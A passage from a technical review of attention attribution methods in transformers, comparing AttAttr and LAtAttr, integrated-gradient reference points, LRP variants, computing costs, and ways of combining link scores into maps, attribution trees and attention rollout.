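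The two problems also have different causes. Joint scaling misses a₂ because it overwrites b, but one could scale all layers together without overwriting anything. Each layer would compute its attention weights from the vectors it receives and then multiply them by α. IG would score these multipliers, much as Michel and colleagues took gradients with respect to a mask on each head. In the toy model, b would be α times the already reduced weight of a₂, and the output along the path would be 0.24α³. Each of the three links would score 0.08, for a total of 0.24, so this version credits the steering link and counts the output only once.

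This version has a drawback too. For small α, the later layers would compute their attention from vectors that have received almost no context, so their maps might look nothing like those in the normal run. Ye and colleagues do not consider this version. Their argument against fixing all the maps by hand is convincing, but it does not show that scaling the layers separately is the only remedy or the best one.

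### What does AttAttr scale?

Ye and colleagues present LAtAttr as a new technique that fixes a flaw in AttAttr. Whether it is new depends on what AttAttr does, and published descriptions of AttAttr conflict.

Hao and colleagues define their method for one transformer layer and multiply the maps of all heads in that layer by α. They do not state whether later layers recompute their attention or keep the weights from the original run. Ye and colleagues define A as the list of maps for every layer, so α scales the maps of all layers at once. *Timing-Aware and Interpretable Self-Attention for Event-Based Wearable Task Transition Detection* (Ouyang, Chen and Epps, 2026) describes AttAttr as scaling one head at a time and leaving the others unchanged.

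The disagreement appears in the formulas. Hao and colleagues write A for the maps that α multiplies and A_h for the single head being scored. Ouyang and colleagues write the single head in both places. Ye and colleagues drop the head index and let A range over the layers.

These small differences in notation can lead to quite different scores. For example, if two heads in the same layer are each sufficient for a prediction, scaling one at a time would give both a score of zero, for the same reason as with the redundant layers above. Scaling them together would divide the credit between them.

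Ouyang and colleagues criticize AttAttr partly because the output at the reference point varies from head to head, which makes scores from different heads hard to compare. That is true of the method as they read it, but in Hao and colleagues' formula all heads in a layer share the same reference point, which varies only from layer to layer. The misreading probably did not harm Ouyang and colleagues' experiments, which used link scores to interpret a small model that detects when a person switches tasks, based on eye and head movements recorded by a wearable device. The model has a single attention head, whose output goes straight to a feedforward network. With one head in one layer, scaling a head, a layer or the whole model is the same operation.

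The documentation of the released code does not resolve the question. The README of Hao and colleagues' *attattr* gives the command for computing link scores but does not specify which layers the script scales or how it handles the others. The README of Ye and colleagues' *EvalQAExpl* lists "atattr" and "latattr" as separate options, which confirms that they compared two implementations but not that the first matches the original AttAttr.

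Going by the wording of the original paper, scaling one layer at a time was not new in 2021, but it is unclear whether Hao and colleagues recomputed the attention maps in later layers or held them at their stored values. The simplest way to implement their formula is to replace the maps in one layer and let the rest of the model run normally. If their script does this, AttAttr and LAtAttr produce identical link scores, and Ye and colleagues' contribution is the argument for the procedure and its application to question answering. If the script holds the later maps fixed, LAtAttr is a real change. It seems best to treat LAtAttr as a clarification of AttAttr until someone shows that the two differ.

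Ye and colleagues' experiments are still useful under either reading as a comparison of joint and layer-wise scaling. The layer-wise version did significantly better in one of their three question-answering tests. The ambiguity is a bigger problem for other papers that report "AttAttr scores" without specifying which maps they scaled, since readers can't tell which method produced the numbers.

### Evidence for holding attention constant

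LAtAttr counts a link's effect on later attention patterns, which is an improvement only if gradients measure that effect reasonably well. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that a related explanation method became more accurate when it ignored such effects.

They studied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which is a different method from LAtAttr despite the similar name. LRP distributes the model's output backward, layer by layer, until every input token has a share, called its relevance. At each attention step, the relevance could go to the values, to the attention weights, or to both. The AttnLRP variant gives half to the values and half to the weights, then passes the weights' half back through the softmax to the queries and keys. The CP-LRP variant treats the weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the values.

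You et al. applied both variants to BERT-base models trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews, using single sentences from the SST dataset and full reviews from IMDB. For comparison, they masked one token at a time and measured the leave-one-out effect, which is the change in the model's raw score for the class it had predicted. For each text, they computed the correlation between the tokens' relevance and their leave-one-out effects, then averaged the correlations over texts. They also mixed the two variants by holding the attention weights constant in only some layers.

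| Layers with attention weights held constant | Correlation on SST | Correlation on IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| None (AttnLRP) | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 1 to 6 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 7 to 12 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| 11 and 12 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| All (CP-LRP) | 0.52 | 0.26 |

On SST, treating the weights as constants more than doubled the correlation, and nearly all the gain came from the upper half of the model. Layer 10 gave the largest single-layer gain, raising the correlation to 0.32. You et al. conclude that passing relevance through the softmax is a major source of error, especially in middle and late layers.

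The IMDB results give this conclusion much weaker support. The overall gain was only 0.01, the lower half of the model benefited more than the upper half, and holding the weights constant in just the last two layers made the correlation worse. You and colleagues suggest that the gain was small because longer texts contain more correlated features. This may be right, but it does not explain why the late layers behaved so differently on the two datasets.

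The comparison also depends on the standard used. In a second test, You and colleagues removed tokens cumulatively, in order of relevance, and measured how well each ranking separated important from unimportant tokens. AttnLRP did slightly better than CP-LRP on SST (0.83 against 0.79), and CP-LRP did better on IMDB (6.75 against 6.36). Ranking tokens by their leave-one-out effects scored lower than both, at 0.78 on SST and 3.14 on IMDB. Removing one token at a time can miss important tokens when others carry the same information, so disagreement with leave-one-out is not always a fault.

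### How far this bears on LAtAttr

The closest counterpart to CP-LRP for link scores would be to scale one layer while the later layers keep their attention weights from the original run. In the toy model, this gives a₁ and b scores of 0.24 and a₂ a score of 0. Like joint scaling with overwritten maps, it ignores a link's effect on later attention weights. But if gradients through later attention mostly add noise in real models, such a method could still be more accurate on average than LAtAttr.

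The results of You and colleagues are only indirect evidence for this, because they scored tokens rather than links and used LRP rather than gradients. They identify two weaknesses in AttnLRP, and neither carries over directly to LAtAttr:

- **Dividing relevance at products.** AttnLRP splits relevance equally whenever two quantities are multiplied, so the result depends on the order of multiplication. You and colleagues give the example 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network multiplies 2 and 3 first, the three numbers get relevance 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 and 4 first, they get 12, 6 and 6. IG depends only on the function that a network computes, so it gives the same scores in both cases.
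- **Approximating the softmax.** AttnLRP replaces the softmax with a linear approximation around its actual inputs. This can fail when the removal of a token would change the attention weights a lot. LAtAttr averages gradients from many points on a path, which should make it less dependent on any one approximation.

CP-LRP avoids the softmax approximation as well as the equal split between weights and values, so its advantage on SST can't be attributed to the softmax alone. But the results don't suggest that integration solves the problem. You et al. also tested IG for tokens, and its correlation with leave-one-out was −0.05 on SST and 0.00 on IMDB.

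Leave-one-out effects include changes in later attention, because every later layer computes new weights without the masked token. CP-LRP ignored these changes and still matched the effects better than AttnLRP did. The more plausible reading is that AttnLRP estimated the steering so badly on SST that leaving it out was better, so this result does not show that steering is unimportant.

The results are therefore evidence against assuming that recomputed attention always gives better scores, but only weak evidence against LAtAttr in particular. You et al. note that they tested only BERT and a simple linear attention network, and that masking tokens may produce unusual inputs. A direct test would compute link scores for the same model twice, once with later attention recomputed and once with it held constant, and compare both sets with the effects of deleting the links. Doing this separately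 for each layer would be especially informative because the effect varied so much by layer on SST.

### Computing cost

Layer-wise scaling takes more computation than joint scaling because each layer needs its own path. With 12 layers and 20 steps per path, it takes 12 × 20 = 240 passes, each consisting of a forward and a backward run. Joint scaling takes 20 passes, since each backward run provides gradients for all layers. With 32 layers, layer-wise scaling takes 640 passes and joint scaling still takes 20.

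A program can reduce the gap by storing vectors from the original run. The layers below the scaled one produce the same vectors every time, so each forward pass can start at the scaled layer, and the backward run can stop there. For 12 layers, each step then requires 12 + 11 + … + 1 = 78 layer computations instead of 144, and the total is equivalent to 130 full passes. The points on the path are also independent, so a graphics chip can process several at once. The example command for *attattr* sets a batch size of 16 and four batches, which probably means 64 points on the path in groups of 16.

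Using a single step takes the least compute. At α = 1, every layer has its normal attention, so the starting state is the same for every layer being scored. One forward and backward pass then gives the gradients for all layers, including the effects of each link on later attention. This is the attention-times-gradient score from earlier, which can be seen as the one-step version of LAtAttr. For GPT2-XL, the 48-layer model that Wang and colleagues studied with such scores, LAtAttr with 20 steps would take 960 passes instead of one. The single step brings back the saturation problem, but for large models the savings in compute may well be reason enough to use it.

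The storage needed for the scores grows with the square of the text length. A model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer has 32 × 32 × 1,000 × 1,000 links on a text of 1,000 tokens, or about a billion. At two bytes per score, the scores take up about 2 gigabytes. In models that generate text, the mask sets almost half of these links to zero, so about 512 million remain. A text of 10,000 tokens would have about 100 billion links before masking, and their scores would take up around 200 gigabytes.

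LAtAttr needs less memory because it can finish one layer before starting the next. Each layer in the 1,000-token example has 32 million links, and their scores take up 64 megabytes. The program can save the highest scores, or add the map to a running total, and then discard the rest. Joint scaling has to accumulate gradients for all billion links at the same time. The difference in peak memory is smaller than the difference in these figures, however, because backpropagation in LAtAttr also needs the attention maps of the layers above the one it is scoring, unless the program recomputes them.

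## What it means to start from zero attention

All the variants described so far start the path from an attention map of all zeros. Hao and colleagues describe this as a state in which tokens "do not attend to each other". Every link score measures a change from that state.

Several papers propose requirements for a reference point. Sundararajan and colleagues want it to be neutral, carrying no signal and producing an output near zero, as a black image does for an object classifier. Ouyang and colleagues add that the output at the reference point should be the same in every comparison, because otherwise equal scores may not mean the same thing. Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, argue that a reference point inside a network should be a state the network computes from some reference input. These requirements can conflict. According to *Understanding Integrated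 Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020), a reference point that is the same for all inputs and close to real data may not exist.

Zero attention fails Cui and Fan's requirement outright and meets the other two only in some set-ups.

### A state the model never produces

Halfway along the path from zero, each row of an attention map sums to 0.5 instead of the usual 1, and only the end of the path is a map that the model could have computed. No text produces the all-zero map, because the softmax is built from exponentials, which are always positive. (The GPT-OSS models, whose rows can sum to less than 1, can get close to zero but can't reach it.)

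Sundararajan and colleagues had a similar problem with text, where an embedding of all zeros is not a valid input. They defended the all-zero baseline by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero is the limiting case of an unimportant word. This argument doesn't apply to attention weights, because a head can't shrink all the weights in a row at once. When a head has nothing useful to add, it tends to put its weight on the separator or the first token.

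That habit suggests a different defense. The rest of the model receives only the weighted sum of the value vectors, not the attention map itself. A row with all its weight on a token with a very short value vector therefore gives nearly the same sum as a row of zeros. If the text contains such a token, the start of the path affects later computation in nearly the same way as a state the head is often in. How close the two are depends on the model, since an attention sink's value vector is not always negligible. The defense is also weaker for a whole layer, because its heads are probably seldom all idle at once.

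Sarpong and Commey raise a more general objection to paths of this kind. They call the zero reference "often pathological" because the early part of a straight path from zero lies outside the model's training data, and training does not constrain the gradients there. This matters most for confident predictions. When the output has saturated at the actual attention, IG takes most of the score from the steep part of the path nearer zero, where the states least resemble normal operation.

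Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, tested how much this matters for image classifiers. Recent variants of IG use generative models to bend the path so that it passes through more realistic images, but they usually change the reference image too. Kavak and Wachinger separated the two changes on three datasets and two classifiers. When they straightened the curved paths but kept the endpoints, the scores were as good or better. A straight path from random noise, with no generative model, did at least as well as the curved paths. Averaging the scores over several noise images ranked first among 15 methods on seven of nine measures.

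Neither noise nor a blend of noise and a photograph looks like training data, so leaving the data distribution seems to be a smaller problem than choosing a poor reference point. This is only indirect evidence about attention, but a curved path could not solve the problem there, because any path that starts at zero starts with an invalid attention map.

In a second paper, *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE*, Cui and Fan (2026) go further and claim that IG cannot be applied to attention maps alone. They argue that a layer computes its attention weights and value vectors from the same incoming vectors, so the two are not independent. This claim is too strong mathematically, because completeness still holds if one keeps the values fixed and varies only the weights. The objection does show that no change to the text would take the model along IG's path, so link scores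 describe an intervention inside the network, much like pruning. In their study of commonsense questions, Cui and colleagues likewise described IG on attention weights as simulating the removal of a head.

### Removing a link or redirecting attention

Suppose a head has attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on two tokens whose values are both 1, and its output is the weighted sum, 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1. At zero attention the output is 0. The gradient for each weight is 1 along the whole path from zero to the actual weights, so the link scores are 0.9 and 0.1. Yet the split between the tokens doesn't affect the output, because any two weights that sum to 1 give an output of 1.

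These scores start from zero attention, so they correctly measure the effect of removing a link but not what would happen if the model attended to something else instead. Cutting the first link and putting nothing in its place would lower the output by 0.9, which matches the link's score. If the head moved its attention from the first token to the second, however, the output would stay at 1.

Deletion experiments differ in the same way. Serrano and Smith rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1 after each erasure, which redirects attention to the remaining tokens. In this example, such an erasure changes nothing. A fair check of link scores should leave the other weights unchanged.

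With values of 1 and 3 instead, the two questions have answers with opposite signs. The output is 1.2 and the link scores are 0.9 and 0.3, so both links seem to raise the output. But moving all the attention to the second token would raise the output to 3, so compared with that alternative, the first link lowers the output.

One way to measure redirection is to take the gradient with respect to the match score s_ij, the number that enters the softmax. Raising one match score draws weight away from all the other links in its row. If g_ij is the gradient of the output F for the attention weight A_ij, then

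$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_{ij}} = A_{ij}\Big(g_{ij} - \sum_k A_{ik}\, g_{ik}\Big)$$

Without the sum, this would be the attention-times-gradient score. The sum is the weighted average gradient of the row, so a link gets credit only if it is more useful than the row's average. With two values of 1, both links score 0. With values of 1 and 3, they score −0.18 and 0.18.

Equal values are a special case of a result by Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) in *On Identifiability in Transformers*. They proved that if a text has sufficiently more tokens than a head's value vectors have dimensions, infinitely many valid attention patterns can give exactly the same output. BERT-base's value vectors have 64 dimensions, so with 128 tokens, a row of weights can shift in at least 63 independent directions without changing its sum or the head's output.

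Such a shift changes the link scores even though it doesn't affect the rest of the model. The scaled map gives the same head output as before at every point on the path, so the gradients stay the same. The scores change because each one is a weight times an average gradient, and the shift changes the weights.

Brunner and colleagues propose subtracting the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the output, and they call the remainder effective attention. In the example with equal values, the effective weights are 0.5 and 0.5 whichever valid pattern the head uses. In BERT, raw attention to the separator peaks in the middle layers, but effective attention does not, which fits the evidence that this attention is mostly a no-op. Effective weights can be negative, but *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a version that remains a probability distribution.

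Link scores can still describe the effect of removing a link. The model did use one particular attention pattern, and cutting a link with a weight of 0.9 removes more than cutting one with a weight of 0.1. The scores become misleading when someone reads them as evidence that the model needed to attend to the first token.

Real models have a milder form of the same problem. BERT adds a learned constant, or bias, to every value vector. Because each row of attention weights sums to 1, this constant reaches the head's output in full wherever the head attends. A path that starts from zero attention adds the constant gradually and divides its effect among the links in the row in proportion to their attention weights. This pulls the link scores toward the raw weights they were meant to improve on. The same applies to any other component that the value vectors in a text share.

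### Is the output at zero attention neutral?

Ouyang and colleagues object that setting attention to zero does not put a transformer in a neutral state, partly because the other heads stay active. As explained earlier, that is not a problem when all heads in a layer scale together. Their objection about residual connections still holds. These connections carry the tokens' vectors around the attention step, so the output at the reference point, F(0), may already favor one answer.

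F(0) also differs between layers, since attention in the other layers stays on while one layer's is off. For example, a prediction with a probability of 0.95 might stay at 0.93 without the attention in one layer and fall to 0.40 without the attention in another. The link scores would then sum to 0.02 in the first layer and 0.55 in the second. Completeness holds in both cases, but the scores are shares of totals that can differ greatly between layers and that change from text to text.

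Joint scaling does better than layer-wise scaling on this point, an advantage to weigh against the problem of overwritten attention maps. With attention off in every layer, no position receives anything from any other, so a BERT classifier computes its answer from the classification token alone. That token is the same in every text, so F(0) is too. A constant F(0) is not necessarily neutral, because it might strongly favor one class. In models that generate text, the prediction comes from the last position, so F(0) varies with the last token.

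Ouyang and colleagues address this problem by building a model in which zero attention removes all information about the input. Their single-head detector of task switches has no residual connection around the attention step, so at zero attention the later layers receive no information about the recorded movements, and the output is always the same. They report an F(0) of 0.424 on a scale from 0 to 1 and consider this reasonably neutral. The value depends on constants that the later layers learn, so the design doesn't guarantee that it will be near the middle. The middle may also be the wrong target, because only 33.7 percent of the two-second windows in their data contained a task switch, and a model with no information about a window should arguably output about 0.34.

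The restriction to one head seems unnecessary, since scaling several heads together would remove all their contributions. F(0) is constant because the residual connection is missing.

A constant F(0) makes the scores easier to read. In one window, the links to periods when the wearer's head was nearly still had a total score of −0.423. This accounts for the whole fall in the output from 0.424 to 0.001, a confident prediction that no switch took place.

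Ouyang and colleagues checked whether the scores were stable by training 165 models, using 15 random starts for each of 11 splits of the participants. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when all models give identical scores. It was 0.744 for a single model and 0.998 for the average of all 165. The second figure adds little, because averaging 165 models that agree at 0.744 gives a reliability of about 0.998 by the standard formula. The first figure is decent evidence that the scores are reproducible, but it does not show that the neutral reference point is the reason, since the paper gives no comparable figure for a model with a residual connection.

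They also added up the scores for each type of event and trained new models on selected types. The table gives each model's AUC, which is the probability that the model ranks a random window with a task switch above a random window without one, where guessing gives 0.5.

| Event types used for training | AUC |
|---|---|
| All ten | 0.909 |
| The three with the largest scores | 0.906 |
| Only the top one (the wearer's head nearly still) | 0.891 |
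| The seven with the smallest scores | 0.776 |

The scores clearly picked out informative events, but the test was easy because one event type was almost enough by itself. Ranking events by plain attention weights might have found it too. Training new models also shows which events carry information about task switches, not which links an existing model relied on.

Removing the residual connection did little visible harm in this small model. Two networks that read the raw signals reached AUCs of 0.915 and 0.918, and neither was significantly better. But removing the connection doesn't help explain an existing model, because BERT, for example, would be a different network without its residual connections. Deep transformers also generally need these connections to train well.

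### Other reference points

For an existing model, one can change the reference point instead. One option is uniform attention, which gives every token in a row of the attention matrix the same weight. Another is a self-only map, in which each position attends only to itself. This arguably fits Hao and colleagues' description of their starting point better than zero does. A third is the attention from a contrasting text, such as "It was warm" for "It was cold". This option comes closest to Cui and Fan's rule that the reference state should come from a reference input.

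Every row in these reference maps sums to 1, as does every row on a straight path from one of them to the actual map. A link's score becomes its change in weight, A_ij − A′_ij, times the average gradient, where A′_ij is its weight in the reference map. The table applies this to the example with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and two values of 1. The self-only row assumes that the position is the first token, and the weights from the contrasting text are invented.

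| Reference point | Starting weights | Output at the start | Score of link 1 | Score of link 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero attention | 0, 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Uniform attention | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Self-only attention | 1, 0 | 1 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Contrasting text | 0.2, 0.8 | 1 | 0.7 | −0.7 |

The last three pairs of scores correctly add up to zero, because the choice between the tokens has no effect. The individual scores are still misleading, because IG treats the rise in one weight and the fall in the other as separate changes, although the softmax ties them together. A valid reference point is therefore not enough to answer the question about redirection for each link separately.

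Applying IG to the match scores before the softmax would fix this example. The path would start with all match scores at zero, which gives uniform attention, and every point on it would give a valid attention map. Both links would score 0. However, adding the same number to every match score in a row can change the IG scores even though it leaves the attention unchanged, so this method would need a convention for fixing that number.

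The valid reference points are not clearly neutral either. Uniform attention passes on the average of all the value vectors, which may contain most of what the model needs. On AG News, Wiegreffe and Pinter's classifier did almost as well with equal weights as with learned ones. A contrasting text has to line up with the original token for token, and a link with the same weight in both texts scores zero however much the model depends on it. (In *LIG* (2026), a method for whole token representations, using a token as its own reference similarly forces its score for itself to zero.) If the values still come from the original text, the starting point also combines one text's attention with another's content, which is again a state the model would not normally produce.

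Another option is to choose the reference point by its output. *FRInGe* (2026) does this for ordinary inputs, defining "no information" as the point where the model's predictions are most uncertain. For attention, one could search for a map that makes the classifier undecided. But Sundararajan and colleagues warn against relying on the output alone, because a tiny, carefully designed change to an image can also bring the score for a class to zero, and the attributions may then reflect that change.

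Kavak and Wachinger's results suggest averaging over many reference points, which for attention could be random valid maps. But with 16 reference maps and 20 steps each, LAtAttr would need 3,840 passes for a 12-layer model instead of 240. Averaging also would not solve the problem of equal values, since random maps average out to roughly uniform attention and would give scores of about 0.4 and −0.4.

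There is little evidence on which reference point works best for attention. Hao et al., Cui et al., and Ouyang et al. all used zero. Cui and Fan tested their rule on internal features of two image models. For an object detector, their scores missed the actual change in class probability by as little as 0.03 on average, compared with 0.98 for a one-step method. But with enough steps, completeness makes this error small for any reference point, so a small error doesn't show that one reference point is better than another.

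Zero attention is a reasonable default for estimating what the output would lose without a link, but it is a poor choice for judging whether the model had to attend where it did. Researchers who use it should report F(0) with the scores, which takes one extra forward pass per layer and shows how much of the output the scores divide among that layer's links.

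## Combining the layer maps into one map

Scoring every link in BERT-base produces 144 matrices for a single prediction, one for each head in each layer. That is too many to read, so researchers reduce them to a single map, a small tree, or one score per token. These reductions measure different things, so a pair of words that stands out in one can be missing from another.

### Adding up heads and layers

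The simplest reduction is a sum. Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021), in *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, another version of the paper that introduced LAtAttr, score each pair of positions by adding its link scores over every layer m and head n:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{m}\sum_{n} \mathrm{Attr}(A)_{mnij}$$

The result estimates how much the output gained from position i drawing on position j, in any head at any depth.

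Adding over the heads of one layer is easy to justify because the summed map still adds up to the layer's total. However, opposite signs cancel, so if one head's link from i to j scores 0.3 and another's scores −0.3, the pair gets 0, the same as a pair that no head uses. Zero is the correct net effect, but it hides the heads' opposing effects. Adding absolute values would reveal them, but the map would no longer add up to the layer's total or show the direction of each effect.

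Adding over layers is harder to defend. With layer-wise scaling, the sum can count the same effect once per layer, as in the toy model with two layers. Layers with large scores also dominate the map. If one layer's scores total 0.55 and another's total 0.02, the second layer will hardly show. That layer may matter little, but redundancy can also make a layer's total small. Dividing each layer's scores by their total would make every layer sum to 1, but large positive and negative scores can cancel to a total near zero, and dividing by it would inflate them enormously.

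### Taking the maximum

Hao and colleagues sum each link's scores over the heads within a layer and, for one purpose, take the maximum of these sums over layers. If a^ℓ_ij is the summed score of link (i, j) in layer ℓ, the link's combined score is the largest a^ℓ_ij in any layer. This score is high if the link was strong in at least one layer. The invented scores below show how far the maximum can differ from the sum over layers.

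| Pair | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Sum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak but steady | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Strong once | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mixed signs | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

Taking the maximum across layers avoids repeated counting, and scores from different layers can't cancel. But it ranks the steady pair last and gives the highest score to a pair whose net effect may be zero. It still favors layers with large totals. If the scores are noisy, the highest of 12 tends to be an overestimate.

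These weaknesses matter less when the goal is to find one link that the model overreacts to, as Hao and colleagues did. They extracted the highest-scoring word pairs from 3,000 examples and inserted them into other texts at the same relative positions. In one MNLI example labeled a contradiction, the top pairs were "floods" with "ice" and "Iowa" with "Florida". Adding these words to other examples changed the model's answers from "neutral" and "entailment" to "contradiction". The most effective insertion, "with" and "math" in the second sentence, cut accuracy on entailment examples from 82.87 percent to 0.80 percent.

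The large drop overstates the evidence for the link scores. Hao and colleagues report the three most effective insertions for each class and compare them with unaltered text, not with random insertions. An extra word can also stop the second sentence from following from the first, in which case the model is right to change its answer. The sentiment results are less affected by this problem because Hao and colleagues used a list to exclude obviously emotional words from the insertions. The most effective sentiment insertion lowered accuracy on positive examples from 92.79 to 54.95 percent.

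### From links to tokens

Many applications need a score for each token. Adding up the links in column j of a map measures how much information other positions draw from position j, and adding up the links in row i measures how much position i draws from other positions.

The two sums also differ in how much they depend on the attention pattern. In a layer scaled on its own, the value vectors stay fixed along the path. Let ḡ_i be the average gradient of F with respect to a head's output at position i. The average gradient for link (i, j) is then v_j · ḡ_i, where v_j is the value vector at j, and the row sum for that head is

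$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,(v_j \cdot \bar g_i) = o_i \cdot \bar g_i$$

where o_i is the head's output at i. The attention weights affect the row sum only through that output. In long texts, as Brunner and colleagues proved, many attention patterns give exactly the same output, and all of these patterns have the same row sums. Their column sums can differ. Column sums are what one needs to tell which tokens the model used, so the more useful of the two is also the less stable.

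Ye and colleagues pool both directions. For a chosen set P of tokens, they add up every link with an end in P:

$$f = \sum_{i \in P \ \text{or}\ j \in P} s_{ij}$$

For example, to test whether a model compared two films by genre, they let P be the occurrences of "documentary" in the passage. When a question has a main part and a subordinate part, they divide the main part's score by the whole question's score, which removes differences in overall scale between texts.

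The pooled score is convenient for groups of words, and it counts a link between two words in P only once, whereas separate scores for the two words would count it twice. But a score can be high because other positions used the word or because the word's position collected useful content from elsewhere. Only the first is a reason to expect that replacing the word would change the answer.

### Attribution trees

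A single map loses the order in which the model combined the words. Hao and colleagues try to keep it by building an attribution tree, a small set of links from different layers that leads from the input words to the prediction. They want links with high scores, but as few of them as possible:

$$\text{Tree} = \arg\max_{\{E^{\ell}\}} \sum_{\ell}\sum_{(i,j)\in E^{\ell}} a^{\ell}_{ij} - \lambda\sum_{\ell}|E^{\ell}|, \qquad E^{\ell}\subset\left\{(i,j) : \frac{a^{\ell}_{ij}}{\max(a^{\ell})} > \tau\right\}$$

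E^ℓ is the set of links kept from layer ℓ, and |E^ℓ| is the number of links in it. Each kept link carries a penalty of λ, so a link is worth keeping only if it scores more than λ. It must also score more than τ times the highest score in its layer. Hao and colleagues set τ to 0.4 in every layer except the last, where they set it to 0 because nearly all links from the classification token to other tokens had positive scores.

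They don't solve this optimization problem exactly. Their greedy algorithm builds the tree from the top down:

1. Add up the heads in each layer and keep the links that pass the threshold.
2. For each token, add up the scores of all links, in all layers, through which it draws on other tokens. The token with the highest total becomes the top of the tree.
3. Go through the layers from the second-highest down to the first. Whenever a kept link runs from a token i in the tree to a token j outside it, place j under i.
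4. Connect the classification token to every token in the tree.

Each token joins only once, so step 3 gives it a single parent. The last step gives most tokens a second parent, so the result is strictly a tree only if the links to the classification token are left out. The algorithm does not use the penalty λ. The threshold and the rule that each token joins only once keep the tree small instead.

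In the MNLI example, BERT correctly predicted that the first sentence entails the second. At the bottom of the tree, most links stay within one sentence and lead to "supplement" in the first and "extra" in the second. Higher up, "add something extra" leads to "supplement", which means nearly the same thing, and everything then leads to the classification token. In a positive film review from SST-2, the words "seldom has a movie so closely" lead to "has", and "the spirit of a man and his work" leads to "spirit". Both groups then lead to the verb between them, "matched".

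Both trees are easy to read and match how a person might explain the answers. This makes them plausible but doesn't show that the model's answers depended on these links. A direct test would be to delete the links in a tree and compare the effect with that of deleting the same number of other links.

The construction sets its threshold relative to each layer's highest score, so a layer whose links total 0.02 can contribute as many candidates as one whose links total 0.55. This can overrepresent weak layers, which is the opposite of the problem with summing. The construction also shows only one route for a word that matters by two, and it leaves out negative links.

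The printed algorithm can also chain two links from the same layer. Suppose layer 5 has strong links from i to j and from j to k. All links in a layer use the vectors that the layer below produced, so i receives information from j's vector as it was before layer 5 added content from k. The tree would show a route from k through j to i that does not exist.

Hao and colleagues also used the trees to measure the distance between linked tokens. In SST-2, which has single sentences, the distance grew steadily from layer to layer. In MNLI, which has sentence pairs, links were fairly local in the first two layers and in layers 6 to 8, and much longer in the top three. They suggest that the model first encodes each sentence locally and then matches the two. The selection rules could distort these distances, since a token that joins the tree at a high layer can't join again at a lower one. Still,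 Brunner and colleagues found a similar trend in BERT without using trees. Adjacent tokens contributed most to a position's vector in the early layers, and the share from tokens more than ten places away was largest in the deeper layers.

### A position is not a word

All of these reductions label link (i, j) with the input words at positions i and j. This is accurate in the first layer. In higher layers, the vector at position j mixes information from several tokens, so a link to j may carry information from a different position. Adding the scores for (i, j) across layers therefore combines links that carry different information.

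Brunner and colleagues measured how much mixing occurs. They ran BERT-base on 408 examples from MRPC, averaging 58 tokens each, and took the gradient of each position's vector with respect to every input embedding. They calculated each input token's contribution to the vector as the length of its gradient divided by the sum of the lengths for all tokens.

| After layer | Median contribution of the position's own token | Positions where another token contributes more |
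|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

By this measure, more than two-thirds of a typical vector comes from other positions after a single layer. Brunner and colleagues criticize methods that sum the attention to a position over several layers, because the position may hold a different mixture in each layer. The same criticism applies to sums and maxima of link scores, and to the labels on attribution trees.

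Other results from the same study are more reassuring. An even split among 58 tokens would give each about 1.7 percent, so a position's own token still contributes about six times its even share at the end. Brunner and colleagues also trained a linear map to recover the original embedding from the vector in the last layer. The input token closest to the recovered embedding was the right one 93 percent of the time. A word's identity therefore mostly survives, even where other words make up most of the vector, so the usual labels are a reasonable first guess. But these results do not show which part of the mixture a given head passed on.

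One could try to correct the labels by dividing each link score among the input tokens according to their gradient shares. If a link from A to B scores 0.3, and B's vector is 60 percent B and 40 percent C, then B would receive 0.18 and C would receive 0.12. Each layer's total would stay the same. But gradient shares only describe what the vector contains, and a head's value matrix may pick out only the part that came from C, in which case C should receive the whole 0.3.

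### Attention rollout

Another response to mixing is to trace routes through several layers, which takes a product of matrices instead of a sum. Suppose that position B draws on C with a strength of 0.5 in layer 1, and A draws on B with a strength of 0.4 in layer 2. Let M₁ and M₂ be the matrices that hold these entries, with zeros everywhere else. The identity matrix I stands for the residual connection. Multiplying out gives

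$$(I + M_2)(I + M_1) = I + M_1 + M_2 + M_2M_1$$

| Entry | Sum of the maps | Product |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B to C | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A to C | 0 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 |

Content from C reaches A through B, and only the product contains an entry for this route. Reversing the order of multiplication, with layer 1 on the left, would make the last term M₁M₂, which is zero because no link in layer 2 starts at C.

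Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, apply this idea to plain attention weights and call it attention rollout. They average the heads in each layer to get a matrix W, combine it equally with the identity, and multiply the results from the bottom layer up:

$$A^{(\ell)} = 0.5\,W^{(\ell)} + 0.5\,I, \qquad \tilde A^{(\ell)} = A^{(\ell)}\tilde A^{(\ell-1)}$$

Entry (i, j) of the final matrix is the sum of the weights of all routes from input token j to position i, where a route's weight is the product of its link weights. Because the rows still sum to 1, one can read an entry as the share of position i's content that came from token j. That reading relies on three assumptions, none of which holds in general: that attention weights are proportions of information passed on, that the residual connection always carries half, and that MLP blocks leave the shares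 unchanged.

Abnar and Zuidema also propose attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the largest possible flow from each token. The smallest weight along a route limits how much that route can carry. They estimate that the computation grows with the fourth power of the text length, compared with the square for rollout.

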